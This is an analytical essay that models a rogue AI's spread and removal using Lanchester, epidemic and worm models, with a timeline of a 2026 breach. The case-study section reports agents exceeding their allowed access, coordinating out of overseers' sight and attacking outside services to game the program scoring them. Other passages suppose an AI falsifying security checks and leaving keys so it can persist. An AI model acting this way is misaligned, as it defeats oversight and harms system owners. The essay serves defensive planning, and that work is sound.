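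Doubling the number of soldiers helps as much as quadrupling the rate at which each one finds guerrillas. But that rate can often increase by a much larger factor than the size of the army can. If informants or captured records let each soldier find guerrillas 100 times as fast, the government in the example would need 1,000 soldiers instead of 10,000. Few governments could achieve the same effect by making their armies ten times as large.

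Kress also describes a model where soldiers can see some of the guerrillas. If the two sides have equal numbers, soldiers who can't see any guerrillas must kill at twice the guerrillas' rate to match them. Soldiers who can see half of the guerrillas need a kill-rate advantage of less than 25%, and those who can see 80% need less than 8%. These figures assume that blind fire starts out as effective as aimed fire and gets worse only as guerrillas die, so they probably greatly understate the value of information when there are a few guerrillas among millions of people.

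Even an army that is clearly winning takes a long time to defeat the last guerrillas. In the example, a government with 20,000 soldiers would lose about 2,700 of them. Near the end, the number of remaining guerrillas would halve about every 200 days. Slavík and Švígler note that in this model it never quite reaches zero. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) also concludes that even a large force would struggle to suppress a small one that is spread through the population.

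### Searching computers instead of villages

A rogue AI hiding on other people's computers has the same advantage as guerrillas, because it can see its targets more easily than defenders can see it. The main difference is how fast defenders can search. If a security program could check 10,000 computers a day and a soldier could question one person a day, the force needed would fall by a factor of 100 under the square-root formula. But an AI that controls a computer may be able to falsify the results of the check, whereas guerrillas can't change what a soldier sees.

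When militants hide among legitimate activity, mistaken attacks also kill civilians. *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars* (Kress and MacKay, 2025) assumes that a fraction β of a government's attacks hit militants and the rest fall at random on the whole population. If militants start as a small part of the population, the percentage of civilians killed by the time every militant is dead is about (1 − β)/β times the percentage of the population who were militants at the start. If a third of attacks are accurate, the percentage of civilians killed is about twice the militants' starting percentage. More force shortens the war but doesn't change this result, so in this model only better information protects civilians.

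The same calculation applies to computers that defenders shut down by mistake. Suppose a rogue AI is using 0.1% of the world's computers. If a third of shutdowns target correctly identified computers and the rest are random, removing the AI would also mean shutting down about 0.2% of legitimate computers. If only one shutdown in a hundred targeted a correctly identified computer, that would rise to about 9%. Defenders can turn a computer back on, so these mistakes are much less serious than killing civilians, unless the computer was running a hospital or a power station.

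Mistakes can also strengthen the enemy. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) models a war in which harm to civilians brings the insurgents new recruits, so a government can lose by using more firepower. A company whose servers were wrongly shut down might refuse further inspections, though it wouldn't join a rogue AI, and its refusal would leave the AI more places to hide.

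The aligned side also has a population to protect. Quinlivan's benchmark would require 160 million guards for 8 billion people. By the earlier estimate of how much work chips can do, AI would need about 10 million H100e to match those guards' working hours, more than 60% of the H100e operating at the end of 2025. Most of this compute would be wasted, since an AI in a data centre can't patrol a street. But one program can monitor thousands of computers at once, and AI guards don't need rest. By contrast, Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of a human army is always deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets only two years between tours to recover and retrain.

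Deitchman's model is harder to apply to a rogue AI that can copy itself, because the number of guerrillas in the model can only fall. Both sides can restart deleted copies, so the rogue AI couldn't wear defenders down as guerrillas do. But the aligned side's numbers would help it win only if it took computers from the rogue AI faster than the rogue AI captured new ones.

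## Whether a small foothold grows faster than it is removed

A few hundred stolen chips are a tiny share of the world's compute, but they might be the start of something larger. Let R be the compute that a rogue AI holds, g the rate at which each unit of it brings in more, and h the removal rate, which is the fraction that defenders find and shut down per unit of time. Then

dR/dt = (g − h)R

The foothold grows only if the AI gains machines at a higher rate (g) than defenders remove them (h), with both rates measured per machine held. It then doubles every 0.69/(g − h). The AI keeps a captured machine for an average time of 1/h, so it has to gain more than one new machine per machine held in that time. For instance, if defenders take 30 days on average to find and remove a machine, an AI with 100 machines has to gain more than 100 others every 30 days.

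Very small footholds can also die out by chance, even when g is larger than h. If defenders find machines one at a time and at random, a foothold of n machines eventually dies out with probability (h/g)^n. If g is twice h, a foothold of one machine has a 50% chance of dying out, while a foothold of ten has about a 0.1% chance. The chance is higher than this formula gives if finding one machine leads defenders to the rest.

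### Keeping up with the world's stock

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If that growth rate continues, a rogue AI's share rises only if its compute more than triples each year, or doubles in less than about 7.6 months. An AI that doubled its compute every year would have more chips each month but a shrinking share of the total.

Suppose an AI starts with 100 H100e. To hold 1% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, it would need 200,000, or 2,000 times what it has, which takes 11 doublings. The table shows how long reaching 1% would take if the world's stock stayed at 20 million, and if it kept tripling every year.

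| Net doubling time | Time to reach 1% of a fixed stock | Time to reach 1% of a stock that triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 1 month | 11 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 26 years |
| 8 months | 7.3 years | Never |

An AI that earned its money honestly would probably be near the bottom of this table. If it rented chips, earned 10% more than the rent each month and spent all its earnings on renting chips, its compute would double every 7.3 months, barely faster than the world's compute. To grow much faster, it would need to find very profitable work or steal.

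### How size changes the two rates

Neither rate is likely to stay constant. If the AI can reach only K units of compute, growth slows as it runs out of targets:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − hR

The foothold then levels off at K(1 − h/g). The most optimistic estimates for renting, smuggling and hijacking added up to about 163,000 H100e. If the ceiling K is that total and h is a quarter of g, the AI would stop at about 122,000 H100e, or 0.6% of 20 million. Defenders couldn't tell from the first few doublings where it would stop, because early growth would look the same as if there were no limit.

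Large holdings are also easier to see, because they use more electricity and leave more records. Suppose the AI's compute would double every month without removal, and defenders remove 7% a month of a 1,000 H100e holding. If the removal rate rises in proportion to size, it matches the growth rate at about 10,000 H100e, and the holding stops growing. The AI might split itself into ten unconnected holdings that each look small, but they would have more trouble working together.

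Removal could instead become less effective as the foothold grows. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. One reason might be that defenders have a limited number of investigators. Suppose they can remove at most 1,000 H100e a month, and the AI's compute would otherwise double every month. The AI's compute then shrinks if it starts below about 1,440 H100e and grows if it starts above that. An AI that starts with 1,000 loses all of it in less than two months. One that starts with 2,000 has about 10,000 four months later, and defenders fall further behind every month unless they add investigators.

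### Racing a patch against an infection

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, combine Lanchester's equations for combat with equations that epidemiologists use for disease. One army fights while malicious software spreads through its units. Let S be the number of vulnerable units, I the number infected and P the number patched. The infection spreads by contact at rate u, and so does the patch, at rate v. Leaving out losses from enemy fire, which fall on all three groups in proportion to their size, the equations are

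dS/dt = −uSI − vSP

dI/dt = uSI − vIP

dP/dt = vP(S + I)

The number of infected units rises only while uS is greater than vP, so both the number of units patched before the attack and the speed of the patch matter. The table applies these equations to 1,000 machines.

| Patched at the start | Infected at the start | Speed of patch compared with infection | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
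| 50 | 1 | Equal | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | Equal | 185 |
| 1 | 50 | Equal | 760 |
| 50 | 1 | One tenth | 840 |

When a patch and an infection spread equally fast, whichever starts out larger wins easily. But starting 50 times larger barely helps a patch that spreads at a tenth of the infection's speed.

Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, extends the model to two armies that fight each other. In one example, infected units fight at a tenth of their normal strength, and patching is ten times slower than infection. Two identical forces of 1,000 would otherwise destroy each other completely, but if one starts with a single infected unit, it clearly loses. In another example, a 50% higher patch rate lets a force win a battle it would have lost. The numbers in these examples are invented, and Yildiz points out that real malware may spread so much faster than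 armies fight that it either decides the battle almost immediately or makes no difference.

The model's patch is also unusual, since a real patch protects a system only once its owner installs it. Verizon found that it took 55 days for half of the affected systems to be fixed. At that pace, an attacker's holdings that would otherwise double every month would still grow, even if each fix also removed the attacker from the system.

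Nobody can make a patch before someone notices the attack. *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics* (Schramm and Dimitrov, 2012) models this delay. In its example, there are 100,000 machines, of which 100 are infected at the start and 20 are sentinels, which an administrator watches for signs of infection. The infection grows by about 1% per round, and each infected sentinel has a 1% chance per round of raising the alarm. After the alarm, a fifth of the machines install the patch each round.

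Their equations give an even chance that the alarm comes within about 360 rounds, by which time about 3,500 machines are infected. After the alarm, the infection practically disappears in about 40 rounds. Doubling the number of sentinels halves the number of machines infected when the alarm comes, but the alarm comes only about 70 rounds earlier, which is how long the infection takes to double. Doubling this kind of monitoring would therefore alert defenders only one day earlier to something that doubles every day.

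### Worms and botnets

Outbreaks of worms, which are programs that spread themselves, have served as real-world tests of these models. The Code Red worm of 2001, which Moore, Shannon and Brown studied, infected about 359,000 machines in 14 hours. Slammer spread even faster in 2003, and in 2016 Mirai formed a botnet from cameras, routers and other household devices.

| Worm | Early doubling time | Time for 11 doublings at that rate | Approximate peak size |
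|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 94 seconds | 75,000 |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 7 hours | 359,000 |
| Mirai | 75 minutes | 14 hours | 600,000 |

No human team could have removed infected machines as fast as these worms added them. Slammer reached most of the machines it could ever infect within about ten minutes, before most administrators knew it existed. Network operators then blocked much of its traffic within hours. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading after the 19th of the month. In 2017 a security researcher stopped the main version of another worm, WannaCry, on its first day by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in total. A capable AI would be less likely to contain such a mistake.

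Removing the last infected machines takes far longer. A group of companies and researchers took over the web addresses that the Conficker botnet's creators needed to control it, which made it nearly useless to them. But owners had little reason to clean up machines that still worked, and six years later about a million of the 10 million or so were still infected. On those figures, the number halved about every 1.8 years.

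Past computer worms are better evidence of how far a rogue AI could spread, and how much of it would survive removal, than of how fast it would grow. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, whereas a large AI model might take up 500 gigabytes. Copying that takes about 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Copying between data centres would therefore be fast enough for the number of copies to double several times a day. The AI would have more trouble finding machines with enough memory whose owners wouldn't notice the unauthorised use.

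### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents working against the wishes of the company running them. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents, the first on what becomes their message board |
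| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, and its repairs happen to erase the message board |
| 8 July | Agents have a new message board |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into outside services, including Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
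| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the agents' runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They joined gradually, but after one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours.

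The number of attackers grew rapidly, but the compute they held did not. OpenAI had started all of these agents, and they ran on its chips throughout. When it stopped the runs and locked away the main model's parameters, the agents had no computers of their own to fall back on. The incident is therefore weak evidence about g, but better evidence about how long removal takes to begin. OpenAI began removing the agents 68 days after the first note and ten days after they started breaking into outside services. In ten days, a foothold that doubled every day would grow about a thousandfold, and one that doubled every week would nearly triple.

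Hugging Face was quicker. The intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and by the following Thursday it had detected them, closed the flaws they had used and rebuilt the affected machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI flagged the attack and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models refused to help with the analysis because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available Chinese model on its own computers. Defenders who rely on commercial models could lose time this way, whatever their share of compute.

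The dates are good evidence that weak governance did more to cause the incident than unstoppable capability. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards. The people who responded on 5 July didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, and OpenAI admitted, according to Axios, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, the July attack probably wouldn't have happened. The agents also weren't trying to survive or spread. They had been given extremely hard test problems and, Forlini reports, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that would score their answers.

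Capability still mattered, since less able agents would have failed however careless their supervisors were. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and they had a new message board within three days of losing the old one. On 19 July a different model, in a separate test, found a key the agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. An AI that wanted to persist could leave keys deliberately, so shutting down every running copy wouldn't be enough if a later one could find them. Better governance would have ended this incident sooner, but if the agents had been trying to escape, an equally careless response might have led to a much worse outcome.

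### Tests of self-replication

Evaluators usually test the steps of self-replication separately in a closed environment, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's files and starting the copy. In 2025, Somani and colleagues listed autonomous replication among the abilities for which researchers had already seen warning signs. The AI Security Institute's tests during 2026 showed that models had since become much better at breaking into networks, a related skill.

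A model that passes every part could probably make at least one copy of itself. Whether the copies would multiply depends on how long each one lasts while people are looking for it, and closed tests rarely include anyone looking. In May 2026, METR concluded that agents couldn't keep a large rogue deployment running against determined opposition. In other words, it judged that the growth rate g was still below the removal rate h inside a well-defended company. The removal rate could be far lower on a neglected server elsewhere.

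A more informative test would place a model in a small simulated internet with active defenders and measure whether its foothold grew or shrank over several weeks. The result would still depend on how closely the simulated computer owners resembled real ones, many of whom never check for intrusions.

### Removing an AI from the whole world

If a rogue AI had already spread worldwide, governments might consider drastic ways to remove it. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could perhaps carry out alone and at short notice. It concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, but it does not cover more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

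The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold. The explosions might also disable the electricity grid, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war.

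An electromagnetic pulse would also damage both sides' chips. Against a rogue AI with 1% of the world's compute, it would destroy about 99 aligned chips for every rogue one and leave the shares unchanged. If the pulse destroyed 90% of the rogue AI's compute, and the AI could still double its compute every month, it would recover in a little over three months, while people were trying to restore their power supply.

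Shutting down the internet would mostly reduce g, by making it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would be complete, because the internet has many redundant routes and no single owner. A shutdown would also disrupt essential services everywhere and delay the patch. In one of the extensions that Yildiz proposes, an army that restricts its own communications slows the infection, the patch and its own fighting by the same proportion. A shutdown might still be worthwhile if defenders used the time for work that doesn't need the internet, such as inspecting data centres in person.

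The remaining option is specialised AI that hunts the rogue AI or competes with it for computers. Of the three, only this one could raise the removal rate without harming everything else. If the hunters could copy themselves from machine to machine, they would behave much like the patch in Schramm and Gaver's model and would do best if they were already widespread before the rogue AI appeared. Vermeer considers the idea speculative and warns that people could lose control of the hunters too. Governments would be reluctant to release a self-spreading program into everyone's computers as a precaution, but waiting for an emergency would give up the early start.

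All these measures also depend on someone deciding to use them. In RAND's exercises, a week passed before the players learned that AI agents were responsible. The designers chose that delay, so it isn't a finding, but OpenAI took about as long to discover what its own agents had done. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials could lose more time arguing about whether the situation was serious enough.

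During a week's delay, a foothold that doubles daily grows 128-fold, but one that doubles monthly grows by less than a fifth. Officials probably wouldn't know which they were facing. Players in RAND's exercises therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that these included isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. If the attacker turned out to be a foreign government, the owners of the isolated data centres would have lost a week's business. But if it was an AI whose foothold doubled daily, isolating them on the first day could prevent seven doublings, as long as the AI hadn't already spread elsewhere.
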